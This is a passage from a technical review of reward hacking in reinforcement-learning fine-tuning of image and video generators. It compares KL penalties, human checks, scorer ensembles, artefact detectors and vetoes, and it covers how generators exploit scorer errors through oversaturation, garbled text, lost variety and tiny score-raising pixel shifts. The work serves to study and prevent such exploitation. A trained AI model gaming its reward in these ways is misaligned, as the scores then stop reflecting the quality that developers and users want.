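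Gemini's figures are also somewhat too high, because Gemini chose the checkpoints and judged them on the same prompts. If five checkpoints were equally good and their errors independent, the highest-scoring one would appear nearly 2 points better than it was. Another Gemini model wrote the questions for the combined reward, which could further favour runs trained on that reward.

People voted on the finished models in blind comparisons with other generators on Arena's site. FLUX.2-dev's rating rose from 1,133 to 1,202, which corresponds to beating the original about 60% of the time. This win rate is between GPT-5.4's and Gemini's estimates for the final version with Arena's scorer. The result is good evidence that the combined reward improved the generator, but people didn't vote on the successive checkpoints or on the generators trained only on preferences, so the votes can't show when a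 run starts to go wrong.

Voting on the checkpoints could have required few labels compared with the scale of the training. Each run scored 1,152 images per round for 150 rounds, or 172,800 images. Five human checks of 784 comparisons each would add 3,920 comparisons, about one for every 44 images scored. At 15 seconds per comparison, that is a little over 16 hours of rating for one question.

Reading failures can reveal problems that a win rate doesn't show. Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of their best checkpoint at an earlier stage and found recurring problems with garbled or unrequested text and with the drift towards photographs. They then built automatic detectors for both. Such detectors are useful for known faults, but people still have to look for new ones.

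### Fresh labels as part of the training

Some projects collect human labels during training to build the reward itself. The earlier method D3PO had people label images as the generator produced them, and needed about 5,000 to 10,000 labels per task. *HERO* (Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reduced this to about 500 on Stable Diffusion. In every round, a person sorts a new batch of images into good and bad and picks the best one. A small network learns from these choices to represent images as vectors, and each image's reward is the similarity between its vector and the best image's vector. The next batch starts from noise close to the noise that produced the good images.

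Hiranaka and colleagues report that HERO needed a quarter as much feedback as the best existing method to correct distorted bodies. The reward changes every round, so a generator has less time to exploit a fixed error, and the person giving feedback can reject new faults as they appear. But the tasks were narrow, such as drawing exactly one blue rose in a vase. Rewarding similarity to a single image may also reduce variety, and the researchers warn that drawing more of the new batch from the best image's noise can do the same. Because the same person's choices supply the reward throughout, separate raters would still have to check the result.

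*Seedream 2.0* (2025) describes a similar approach for a general-purpose generator, a predecessor of ByteDance's Seedream 3.0. Its developers trained the scorers on human preference labels for images from various trained models. This should help the scorers judge images unlike those from older generators, where scorers make their largest errors according to Gao and colleagues' account of overoptimisation. Using these labels doesn't by itself show how often developers need to refresh them. Testing that would require comparing human ratings of images from two otherwise identical runs, one with a fixed scorer and one with a scorer retrained at set intervals.

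### Raters who like vivid pictures

People who choose between two images in a few seconds may favour the same strong colours that a scorer favours, especially a scorer trained on quick choices. They would then approve of the features that the human check was meant to catch.

The votes on Arena's site are open to this objection. Arena trained its preference scorer on about 5 million votes from visitors to the site, and visitors to the same site later rated the finished generators. Ban and colleagues also acknowledge that such votes capture broad preferences such as aesthetics but carry little information about whether an image includes every requested object. Generators trained on their scorer alone tended to add generic decoration and sometimes left out requested content.

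Asking raters separate questions reduces the problem. In the mood experiment, people preferred the images after training less overall, even though they rated the stronger effect as a better match to the mood. They could see the prompt and separately rated how well the content was preserved. The lettering study is weaker evidence on this point because its failures were oversized letters and missing detail, not vivid colour.

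Developers can measure raters' bias toward saturated images by including pairs in which both images come from the reference model and differ only in saturation. If raters choose the more saturated copy 60% of the time, a trained generator's 60% win rate on quality could come from colour alone. Asking some raters to decide quickly and others to study the images for a minute would show whether the preference lasts. If it does, the scorer may be right to reward those colours, since people like them.

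## Tests of limits on how far the generator may drift

Developers can use human checks to decide when to stop a run. Other safeguards limit how far the generator moves from the reference model during training. The most common is the KL penalty. After the same amount of training, generators trained with it usually make better images than those trained without it, but researchers disagree about whether the penalty does more than slow training down.

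### Computing the penalty

The probabilities of finished images are intractable, so the penalty compares the two generators one denoising step at a time. If the trained generator and the reference model start a step from the same noisy image $x_t$ and add noise of the same size $\sigma_t$, the divergence for that step depends only on the distance between their two means. Summing over the steps gives

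$$D_{\text{path}} = \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\left[\sum_t \frac{\lVert \mu_\theta(x_t,c)-\mu_{\text{ref}}(x_t,c)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right].$$

The average is over noisy images that the trained generator produces. In a flow model, the gap between the means is proportional to the gap between the velocities, so the penalty becomes a weighted squared difference between velocities. The reference model must also process every noisy image, which adds computation.

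$D_{\text{path}}$ compares whole paths from noise to image, and it is never smaller than the divergence between the finished images. In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) credit this bound to DPOK, an early policy-gradient method (2023). They point out that $D_{\text{path}}$ also penalizes changes to the path that leave the finished images the same. Some recent methods replace the exact weights with simpler ones, so their "KL penalty" is only an approximation.

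DPOK included a penalty on drift in training from the start. *PRDP* (Deng, 2024) then compared two penalty weights. With a weight of 0.1, the generator exploited the aesthetic reward. A weight of 10 raised the reward without weakening the match between images and prompts. But the larger weight also slows training, so unless both runs reached the same aesthetic score, the comparison can't show whether the penalty had any benefit beyond that of stopping earlier.

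### Equal steps or equal reward

Comparing generators at equal reward shows whether a penalty on drift does more than slow training. Suppose a penalty only halves the speed of training. After 1,000 steps, the penalised generator is where the unpenalised one was after 500. A comparison at 1,000 steps would show a lower score and better images, so the penalty would seem to have protected the generator. But stopping the unpenalised run at step 500 would have given the same result in half the steps. At equal reward, the two generators would be identical. If the penalised generator instead makes better images at equal reward, the penalty has changed how training raises the score.

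Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, argue that a KL penalty mainly changes how fast the generator exploits the reward. When their runs with and without it reached comparable rewards, the images had similar faults. Generators trained on rule-based rewards, such as one that checks for the requested objects, simplified the background or left it out. Those trained on preference scorers settled on recurring styles and colours. Liang and colleagues do not report the penalty weights or the scores at which they compared the runs. Their finding agrees with Gao and colleagues' language-model experiments, in which the penalty acted like early stopping.

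Published scores for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium suggest otherwise. The first four rows below come from *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which reuses results from the Flow-GRPO paper where possible. The last two come from He and colleagues, who used DiffusionNFT, a method that trains the velocities without computing the probability of each step.

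| Training | KL penalty | Training score | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO, objects | No | 0.95 | 0.44 | 4.93 |
| Flow-GRPO, objects | Yes | 0.95 | 1.03 | 5.25 |
| Flow-GRPO, lettering | No | 0.93 | 0.58 | 5.13 |
| Flow-GRPO, lettering | Yes | 0.92 | 0.95 | 5.32 |
| DiffusionNFT, objects | No | 0.94 | 0.62 | 4.23 |
| DiffusionNFT, objects | Yes | 0.90 | 0.89 | 4.55 |

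In all three pairs, the training scores are close and both held-out scores are higher with the penalty. The DiffusionNFT pair is the least well matched, but its 0.04 gap in training score is unlikely to explain why HPSv3 was 10.04 with the penalty and 5.66 without it. Between 400 and 1,200 steps, the penalised run gained 0.18 on the training score and lost 1.47 on HPSv3. At that rate, a further gain of 0.04 would lower HPSv3 by about 0.3.

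Zhang and Liu saw uniform pale backgrounds only without the penalty, although accuracy was almost the same with and without it. This suggests the same conclusion, but it may not be independent evidence, because the two models they compared may be the ones in the Flow-GRPO rows above. None of these comparisons used human judgements of image quality.

Passaro and colleagues ran the most careful test. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium three times at each of several penalty weights $\beta$. From each run, they evaluated the first saved version to reach a fixed target. The table shows the settings at which all three lettering runs reached a text score of 0.96. Drift is the Fréchet distance between the trained generator's images and the original generator's. DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgements of visual similarity, measures variety.

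| Penalty weight | Relative training time | Drift | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 219 | 0.128 |
| 4 | 1.85 | 138 | 0.185 |
| 5 | 2.05 | 137 | 0.192 |

A stronger penalty slowed training, but at the same score the generator ended up closer to the original and its images were more varied. Most of the benefit came from raising the penalty weight from 2 to 4. At a weight of 6, some runs didn't reach the target. When the reward was for objects, raising the weight from 1 to 2 didn't slow training.

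These results may not contradict what Liang and colleagues saw. The original generator's variety on the lettering prompts was 0.258, and training removed about half of it with the weakest penalty in the table and a quarter with the strongest. On objects, the loss was 46% at a weight of 1 and 39% at a weight of 3. Someone comparing a few sample images could easily find both generators repetitive. The penalty seems to reduce the damage at a given reward but not prevent it. Passaro and colleagues measured drift and variety, not whether people liked the images, so it is unknown how much people would notice.

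Their own method adds a direct reward for variety and closeness to the original. For an image $x$, one version of this extra reward is

$$r_{\text{extra}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p_\theta}\lVert x-x'\rVert^b - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{ref}}}\lVert x-y\rVert^b, \qquad 0<b<2.$$

The first term rewards an image's distance from the generator's other images for the same prompt, and the second penalises its distance from the reference model's images. Both distances are measured in the generator's internal representation, so no extra network is needed. At a penalty weight of 4, the two terms cut drift on the lettering task from 138 to 125 and raised variety from 0.185 to 0.197. Training took 2.5 times as long as with the plain penalty at a weight of 2.

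### Penalising only suspicious images

GARDO, the method of He and colleagues that penalises only images with unreliable scores, is meant to keep the protection of a KL penalty while avoiding most of the slowdown. For each scorer, it calculates an image's win rate $w$, the share of other images in the batch that it outscores. The suspicion score is

$$U(x) = w_{\text{train}}(x) - \tfrac12\big(w_{\text{aesthetic}}(x) + w_{\text{ImageReward}}(x)\big).$$

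An image that beats 95% of the batch on lettering, but only 40% on the aesthetic score and 20% on ImageReward, gets a $U$ of 0.65. The KL penalty applies only to the images with the highest $U$, about 10% of the batch.

GARDO also resets the reference model to the current generator when the KL divergence passes a threshold or after 100 updates, whichever comes first. To preserve variety, it multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group.

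The table shows results after 2,000 steps of training on objects. The two ordinary GRPO runs leave out the division by the group's standard deviation. Leaving it out had slightly improved most held-out scores in runs without a penalty.

| Generator | Training score | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| GRPO, penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
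| GARDO without the variety term | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO and GRPO without a penalty have nearly equal training scores, so slower training doesn't explain GARDO's higher HPSv3. GARDO and the ordinary penalty are compared only at equal steps. The run with the ordinary penalty had a higher HPSv3 but a much lower training score, and the table doesn't show how its images would look at a training score of 0.95. The DiffusionNFT experiment is a fairer comparison. GARDO reached a training score of 0.95 with an HPSv3 of 12.17 after 400 steps, while the ordinary penalty reached a training score of 0.90 with an HPSv3 of 10.04 after 1,200 steps.

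He and colleagues also report the aesthetic score and ImageReward as unseen measures, although GARDO uses both to decide which images to penalise. HPSv3 and PickScore are better evidence because they are not used in training. He and colleagues did not have people compare the images.

Resetting the reference model weakens the limit on drift. After each reset, the penalty measures distance from the new reference, so the generator can move far from the original model in many small steps. Zhu and colleagues warn about this kind of gradual drift in methods whose reference follows the generator too closely. In one of their lettering runs with a fast-moving reference, the pictures collapsed to plain text on flat backgrounds.

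He and colleagues argue that an ordinary penalty also keeps a generator from learning new abilities. They trained on prompts for one to nine objects and then asked for ten, which the original generator drew correctly only 1% of the time. After 2,000 steps, accuracy on ten objects was 28% without a penalty, 27% with a penalty weight of 0.01, 9% with a weight of 0.04, and 38% with GARDO. The 0.04 penalty limited what the generator learned in those 2,000 steps. The 0.01 penalty lowered accuracy on the trained counts from 77% to 56% but made almost no difference on ten objects.

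### A reference model with guidance

Some training methods generate images without classifier-free guidance to save computation. Zhu and colleagues argue that the usual KL penalty then pulls the generator towards a poor target, because the original generator is much weaker without guidance. Their method, centred reward distillation (CRD), instead uses the original generator with guidance as the reference. They also multiply the penalty for each image by its reward, scaled from 0 to 1, so the generator can drift more freely on low-scoring images than on high-scoring ones.

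Zhu and colleagues compare final scores after different amounts of training, and some are nearly equal. On objects, CRD scored 0.93 with an ImageReward of 0.98, while DiffusionNFT scored 0.92 with an ImageReward of 0.63. On lettering, CRD and Flow-GRPO with its ordinary KL penalty both scored 0.92. Their aesthetic scores were almost the same, but CRD's ImageReward was lower, at 0.87 against 0.95. CRD's advantage over Flow-GRPO is therefore mainly speed, since Zhu and colleagues report that it converges much faster.

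AWM, another method in their comparison, provides stronger evidence that guidance matters. With guidance, it scored 0.96 on both text and ImageReward. Without guidance, its text score was 0.97, but its ImageReward fell to −0.64, far below the original generator's 0.87. However, guidance also made the images oversaturated. *Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that limiting drift isn't enough. Its method regularises the direction of each update to preserve the part that matches the original generator's response to guidance.

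### Anchoring to data

An ordinary KL penalty depends on the reference model's predictions for noisy images that the trained generator produces. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* that these predictions can become unreliable as training continues, because the generator drifts towards noisy images unlike any in the reference model's training data.

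To test this, they trained the video generator Cosmos2.5 with a KL weight of 0.1, which they describe as very large. The KL divergence levelled off around the middle of training, but later videos still developed unrealistic noise textures, so a stable divergence doesn't guarantee stable quality. The reference model's predictions weren't necessarily wrong, because noise textures may add little to a correctly computed KL divergence.

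Their alternative, data-regularised diffusion reinforcement learning (DDRL), mixes ordinary diffusion training into the reward training. The program adds noise to existing images or videos and trains the generator to predict that noise, while the reward term works as before. In simplified form, the loss is

$$\lVert \epsilon_\theta(\tilde x_t,t,c)-\epsilon\rVert^2 - \hat A\,\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c),$$

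where $\tilde x_t$ is a noisy version of an existing example and $x_t$ comes from the generator. The examples can be real or made in advance by the reference model, which developers then no longer need during training. Ye and colleagues prove that an idealised version has the same kind of optimum as ordinary KL-regularised training. Their practical algorithm leaves out a transformation of the reward that appears in the idealised objective, so the proof doesn't fully cover it.

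The added term corresponds to the KL divergence in the opposite direction, $\text{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_\theta)$. This direction heavily penalizes failing to produce things found in the data but only lightly penalizes occasional strange images. Suppose a generator makes garish images 10% of the time and otherwise matches the reference model, which makes such images once in a million. The divergence used in DDRL would be about 0.11, and the ordinary one about 1.06. If DDRL protects better, it is probably because its training examples are reliable, not because it penalizes each strange image more.

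Ye and colleagues trained Cosmos2.5 for 256 iterations in each of four runs: one with DDRL, one with DanceGRPO, which has no KL penalty, and two with Flow-GRPO at different penalty weights. People then compared each trained generator's videos with the original generator's. Only the DDRL generator won more comparisons than it lost, with 32% won, 16% lost and the rest tied. The other three each won at most 8% and lost at least 32%.

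This comparison is at equal iterations, so stopping the other methods earlier might have narrowed the gap. A larger set of votes covered eight cases, from two sizes of Cosmos2.5 and four combinations of task and reward. DDRL beat the original model and both competing methods in all eight. DanceGRPO had a higher reward than DDRL in five cases, as one would expect if it exploited the score more. But in seven cases DanceGRPO lost to DDRL by a smaller margin than the original model did, so it may often have improved the videos too.

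Most of these results concern video. NVIDIA, where several of the researchers work, describes another test with human votes, in which DDRL trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on lettering. Ye and colleagues say existing methods produced oversimplified images in this setting, similar to the lettering failures in other studies.

Ye and colleagues overstate the role of the usual form of KL regularisation when they call it the primary cause of reward hacking in this kind of training. They also describe DanceGRPO's videos as hacked, and DanceGRPO has no such penalty. The errors being exploited come from the scorer, though a better limit on drift can make them harder to exploit.

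### Small changes that raise the score

Staying close to the reference model doesn't rule out small changes that raise the score, including ones too small for people to see. Suppose training shifts the mean of one late denoising step by $\delta$, and the score has slope $g$ at that point. The best shift maximises

$$g\cdot\delta - \beta\,\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

which gives $\delta = \sigma^2 g/\beta$ and a net gain of $\sigma^2\lVert g\rVert^2/(2\beta)$. The gain is positive for every $\beta$. A stronger penalty makes the best shift smaller, but some shift always pays, because the gain grows with its length and the penalty with its length squared.

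The penalty also doesn't measure how visible a change is. For a generator whose internal representation has 16,384 numbers, shifting every number by 1% of the step's noise adds about 0.8 to the KL divergence, while picking the best of 16 ordinary images adds about 1.8. If the small shift follows the scorer's gradient, it may raise the score even though the picture looks the same.

It is still unknown whether trained generators learn such shifts. None of the experiments above tested for them, and the decoder or the remaining denoising steps may remove them. One test would be to blur images from the trained and original generators slightly, or save them as JPEGs, and score them again. If the trained generator's scores fell much more than the original's, part of the gain would depend on fine pixel patterns.

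### Cheaper limits

Passaro and colleagues' results suggest that a KL penalty does more than slow training down, because it preserves more variety at the same reward. Early stopping takes less computation, since it needs no reference model during training, and it still helps when there is a penalty. In the DiffusionNFT run with an ordinary penalty, HPSv3 rose from the original generator's 9.70 to 11.51 after 400 steps, then fell to 10.04 by step 1,200. Liang and colleagues found that training on several rewards together delayed the faults but did not remove them, and they still recommend early stopping as a safeguard.

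Developers can also weaken the training afterwards. Many methods leave the original weights $W_0$ unchanged and learn a small addition $\Delta W$. Clark and colleagues scaled this addition when generating images:

$$W = W_0 + \alpha\,\Delta W, \qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

At $\alpha=0$ the generator is the original, and at $\alpha=1$ it is fully tuned. Values in between give intermediate images, so a developer can look for a good compromise without retraining. But lowering $\alpha$ weakens everything the generator learned in tuning, including real improvements.

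Jena and colleagues studied KL penalties and weight scaling and found limitations in both. Their alternative, annealed importance guidance, starts each image with the original generator and gradually shifts to the tuned one during denoising. The early steps determine the layout, so this should preserve the variety of compositions. In their user study, it improved both diversity and quality. The method probably protects less against odd textures, which form in the late steps, when the tuned generator has more influence.

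*GRPO-Guard* corrects a fault in the clipping that is supposed to limit each update. Clipping acts on the ratio $\rho$ between a step's new and old probabilities. If an update shifts the mean of a step by $\Delta$, and $z$ is the random noise that the sampler drew, then

$$\log\rho = \frac{\Delta\cdot z}{\sigma} - \frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The first term averages to zero, but the second is always negative, so the ratio usually falls below 1. When $\lVert\Delta\rVert/\sigma=1$, only 31% of sampled steps have a ratio above 1, and when it is 4, only 2% do. For images with positive advantages, clipping takes effect only when the ratio rises well above 1, so it often fails to restrain the updates that reinforce high-scoring images. The size of the error also varies between denoising steps.

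*GRPO-Guard* recentres and rescales the ratio at each step so that clipping works in both directions, and balances update sizes across steps. Wang and colleagues report that this reduced the fall in their composite of held-out scores without a heavy KL penalty. The correction limits how far the generator moves in one round but not over a whole run.

*TDPO* (2024) periodically resets the active neurons in the critic, a network that learns to predict rewards for half-finished images. The paper found that these neurons carried over biases from early training, while inactive ones seemed to protect against overoptimisation. Yan and colleagues found a sharp loss of variety under TDPO, but they may have tested the version without resets.

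Choosing a KL weight normally means training several generators. *DeRaDiff* (2026) avoids this by imitating other weights when generating images. By the formula for the KL-regularised optimum, if $p_\beta$ is the best generator for weight $\beta$, the best one for another weight $\beta'$ is

$$p_{\beta'}(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1-\lambda}\,p_\beta(x)^{\lambda}, \qquad \lambda=\beta/\beta'.$$

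Mixing the reference and tuned models with $\lambda=0.5$ imitates training with twice the penalty. *DeRaDiff* applies this mixture at every denoising step. If both models add equal noise, the mixture's mean is $(1-\lambda)\mu_{\text{ref}}+\lambda\mu_\beta$. Mixing at each step only approximates mixing the distributions of finished images, but on several automatic measures the results came close to those of generators trained separately at each penalty weight.

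The method must run both generators for every image. It also assumes that training came close to the optimum for a known $\beta$. A generator trained without a penalty has no such $\beta$, so $\lambda$ would just set how much of each model to use. Developers must still choose $\lambda$ by comparing images, but they can try many values after training only once.

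## Tests of better scorers and of scorer ensembles

Limiting drift does not correct the scorer's errors. Developers can also try to reduce those errors by combining several scorers or by building one that is harder to exploit.

### What combining scores can cancel

Suppose two scorers each report true quality plus an error of spread $\sigma$, and the two errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The error of their average then has a spread of

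$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}.$$

If two scorers' errors each have standard deviation $\sigma$ and are independent, averaging the scores reduces the standard deviation of the error to $0.71\sigma$, a cut of 29%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the cut is only 5%. For $n$ scorers with pairwise error correlation $\rho$, the standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt{(1+(n-1)\rho)/n}$, which never falls below $\sigma\sqrt{\rho}$. At a correlation of 0.8, even an unlimited number of scorers would cut it by only 11%. PickScore and HPSv2, which share a CLIP backbone, probably have some correlated errors.

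Averaging scorers doesn't remove a bias they share. If one scorer adds 0.3 to the scores of saturated images and another adds 0.1, the average adds 0.2, and training will still push the generator towards saturation.

Taking the minimum of the scores is stricter than averaging them. Say a good picture gets 0.70 from both scorers, while a garish one gets 0.95 from the first and 0.50 from the second. The garish picture has the higher average, 0.725 to 0.70, but the good one has the higher minimum, 0.70 to 0.50. However, a mistake by any one scorer can give a good image a low minimum, as would happen if a detector failed to recognise a purple bear. The minimum also gives little protection when the scores come from one network. Freiberger and colleagues made their fooling image by raising the lowest of ten CLIP scores, and all ten went up.

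Pareto methods avoid choosing weights for the scorers. One image dominates another if it scores at least as well on every scorer and better on at least one, and training favours the images that no other image dominates. This test weakens as scorers are added. In a group of 16 images with unrelated scores, an average of 3.4 are undominated with two scorers and 9.5 with four. The image with the highest score on any one scorer is always undominated (ties aside), so an image that exploits only HPSv2 can still be favoured.

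### Similar scorers and different questions

Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev on a weighted sum of PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP score, following a published recipe that added rewards for objects and lettering in two of its five stages. Gemini 3.5 Flash picked the trained model's images over the original's only 29.0% of the time, and GPT-5.4 only 39.6%. After training on PickScore alone, the figures were 46.1% and 51.7%. Combining three CLIP-based scorers clearly did not prevent the damage, but the object and lettering stages may have caused some of it, so this is not a clean test of adding scorers.

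Adding a scorer with a different task worked much better. Ban and colleagues had a language model break each training prompt into about 18 yes-or-no questions in advance, and a VLM answered them for every image. If the image has no hat, a question about the hat's colour counts as "no" without being asked. Training on this checklist alone gave win rates of about 37% with both judges, and the pictures lost detail. Combining it with PickScore gave 57.7% and 53.7%, with each reward covering something the other did not measure.

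*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) includes a small test of adding another scorer of the same kind. Kim and Sim trained generators on HPSv2 and PickScore with two reward-gradient methods, ReFL and DRTune, then repeated the runs with the aesthetic predictor as a third reward. With the third reward, the score on ImageReward, which they did not use for training, went from 1.197 to 1.198 for ReFL and from 1.217 to 1.192 for DRTune. All three training scorers build on CLIP, so the lack of benefit fits the arithmetic for correlated errors.

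The weights given to the scorers in an ensemble can matter as much as the choice of scorers. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3 on PickScore and a lettering reward together. The generator in effect learned only from the lettering reward. Its lettering score reached 0.91, the same as when it was trained on that reward alone, while its PickScore ended at 21.60, just below the original generator's 21.70.

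All these comparisons rely on automatic scores or VLM judges. People voted on some of Ban and colleagues' later generators, but not on these simpler combinations.

### A reward against broken objects

Most of the scorers in Hong and colleagues' pair test could barely tell an intact object from a broken one. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, they therefore built ArtifactReward, which looks only for that kind of fault. It asks the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts, and uses the probabilities of the two answers:

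$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}.$$

Hong and colleagues revised the question given to a VLM without changing the VLM's weights. They started with a one-line question and about 200 images labelled as clean or flawed. In each round, a program collected images that the VLM misclassified using the current question, generated explanations of the errors and revised versions of the question, and kept the versions that best separated clean images from flawed ones. One resulting question mentions irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

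ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs and tied in two, for an accuracy of 0.80, compared with 0.68 for ImageReward. The comparison is fair only if the test pairs were separate from the images used to revise the question, since tuning the question on the test images would inflate ArtifactReward's accuracy.

Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to their earlier training runs on Janus-Pro. GPT-4o again graded the images on the WISE benchmark.

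| Training reward | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| Grounding DINO and ArtifactReward | 0.555 | 0.507 | 0.630 | 0.547 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.506 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
| ORM and ArtifactReward | 0.560 | 0.510 | 0.636 | 0.584 |

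Adding ArtifactReward raised realism in every pair of runs. For the larger generator, training on HPS alone had pushed realism below the untrained generator's 0.547, and adding ArtifactReward raised it well above that level. Aesthetic scores fell clearly only in runs that included HPS, which suggests that HPS training had raised them partly through strong colours that GPT-4o rated as attractive but unrealistic. Fit to the prompt barely changed in the smaller generator's HPS run, rising from 0.296 to 0.300.

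ArtifactReward uses one VLM to judge whether a picture looks unrealistic, and WISE uses another to rate how realistic it looks, so these results would not reveal a flaw that both VLMs miss. On a second benchmark, which uses two language models tuned to grade images, the gain in perceived quality was smaller, from 0.424 to 0.446 for the smaller HPS run. A generator could also score well on ArtifactReward by leaving out things it draws badly, such as hands. Counting hands or tennis rackets in pictures generated before and after training would show whether this had happened.

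### Vetoes on known faults

Ban and colleagues had found that their generator, trained on preferences and checklists, garbled text and drifted towards photographs. They wrote a detector for each fault, using the VLM Qwen3.6-27B as the judge.

The text detector checks a single image for garbled, misspelled or unintentionally repeated text. Photographic drift is harder to judge from one image, so the second detector compares the new image with one that the frozen original generator made for the same prompt. It judges which looks more photorealistic, with the pair presented in both orders, and is used only when the prompt calls for a style other than photography.

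A detected fault cancels any positive preference score:

$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z,0),$$

where $z$ is the normalised preference score and $v$ is 1 if a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. An image with garbled text and a preference score of 1.5 gets 0, and one with a score of −0.5 keeps it. Avoiding the fault earns nothing extra, so the generator can't raise its reward just by pleasing the detectors.

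The table compares this veto with other designs by win rate against the original FLUX.2-dev, for training with Arena's preference scorer and with PickScore. Each win rate has a sampling margin of about ±2.5 points.

| Use of the detectors | Arena scorer, Gemini | PickScore, Gemini | Arena scorer, GPT-5.4 | PickScore, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 58.1% | 56.1% | 61.1% |
| Veto where the fault is relevant | 63.5% | 57.1% | 56.7% | 58.5% |
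| Veto on every prompt | 55.9% | 57.0% | 50.0% | 55.2% |
| Extra reward for passing | 52.6% | 41.9% | 47.3% | 41.1% |

An extra reward for passing the detectors did serious harm, probably because it gave the generator one more automatic score to exploit. The veto avoided that harm but didn't beat training without detectors. Three of the four differences between the first two rows are slightly negative, and chance could explain them all.

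The detectors may still have made the two faults rarer. Clean text accounted for 9% of the wins with the veto, compared with 3% without it. But the run with the veto also clearly lost to the original generator more often, on 234 of the 1,000 test prompts compared with 204 without it. Counting the garbled text in both sets of images could separate these effects, which an overall win rate combines.

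Ban and colleagues got the improvement by averaging the weight changes from the best checkpoint trained with the veto and the best one trained without it. Win rates judged by Gemini rose to 66.0% with Arena's scorer and 62.6% with PickScore. Averaging two checkpoints from the same run gave only 64.4% and 56.1%. The two runs lost on mostly different prompts, with only 92 losses in common, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes.

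People also voted on the Arena-trained version without detectors. It was rated 1,190, compared with 1,133 for the original and 1,202 for the averaged version. Its lead over the original corresponds to a win rate of about 58%, which is good evidence for combining preferences with checklists. The averaged version's lead over it corresponds to a win rate of about 52%, which is within the margin of error. People did not vote on any version trained with the veto alone, so the evidence for the detectors comes from VLM judges.

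Those judges were separate from the VLM used in training, but within the reward, Qwen3.6-27B answered the checklists, ran the detectors and was the starting point for Arena's preference scorer. A fault that Qwen doesn't detect might therefore pass every part of the reward. PickScore, which starts from CLIP, should make the combination more varied. GPT-5.4 rated the averaged PickScore version above the Arena version, but Gemini rated the Arena version higher.

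More preference data gave a clearer benefit. When Arena's scorer was trained on about 10,000 human choices, the combined reward without detectors produced a win rate of 53.7%, as judged by Gemini. The win rate rose to 60.7% with 100,000 choices and 64.2% with 5.6 million. Ban and colleagues also varied the brightness, contrast and saturation of the scorer's training images by up to 5% and added faint noise, so that it would rely less on such details. Variation that small may help against tiny pixel changes, but it can't teach a scorer to reject strongly oversaturated pictures. Their ablations don't isolate the effect of this variation.

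### Four rewards in a consumer model

Tencent's WeChat Vision team used a broader set of specialised scorers for *WeLM-Image* (2026), a generator for WeChat's consumer services. Four separately trained VLM rewards cover fit to the prompt, aesthetics, lettering and visual naturalness. The naturalness reward penalises signs that an image is synthetic, such as plastic-looking textures, repeated small patterns and implausibly even lighting. The aesthetic reward includes a detector for deformed structures, because the team found general-purpose VLMs weak at recognising them.

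The lettering reward penalises any visible text in pictures where text would be out of place. This discourages generators from writing the number of animals instead of drawing them, as one once did. Where text could reasonably appear, it is optional, and the reward penalises only wrong, illegible or malformed characters. The team trained a separate model to spot missing strokes and distorted characters, which open VLMs often miss, especially in Chinese.

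Training normalises each reward separately within the group of images for a prompt, then adds the normalised rewards. This stops a scorer with a wide range from dominating, but it can inflate trivial differences. Suppose four images score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for fit to the prompt, and 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503 for aesthetics. After normalisation, both sets run from about −1.34 to 1.34 in opposite directions, so with equal weights every image gets a total of zero, even though the gap in fit was a hundred times the gap in aesthetics.

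*WeLM-Image* limits this problem in two ways. It weights the rewards by prompt type, so aesthetics and deformation count more for portraits and lettering counts more for posters. It also keeps only prompts whose combined reward varies enough between images. A single reward can still be nearly constant within a group, though, because the filter uses only the combined reward.

WeLM-Image came first among the open generators compared on PRISM-Bench, a benchmark graded by VLMs, with 7.56 against 7.50 for the next best. This is little evidence about reward hacking, because the models differ in architecture, data and every stage of training. Measuring what the four rewards contribute would require comparing the generator before and after the training stage that uses them, and repeating that stage with one reward dropped at a time.

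The same project ran a more informative test of the scorers while preparing data for a task that combines several reference images. The team deliberately corrupted training examples. Fixed thresholds on CLIP similarity, aesthetic scores and similar measures rejected many valid examples, while a VLM judge caught nearly all the corrupted ones and rejected few good ones. But the test did not include images from a generator trained against that judge, which would be harder to judge correctly.

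### Rewards that a program checks

A program can check some properties exactly, which removes one source of error. Ban and colleagues used a partly program-checked reward when they trained Ideogram 4, because their training had damaged its lettering. A VLM first transcribes all the text in the image without seeing the prompt, so it can't simply report the words it expects. A program then compares the transcription with each piece of requested text:

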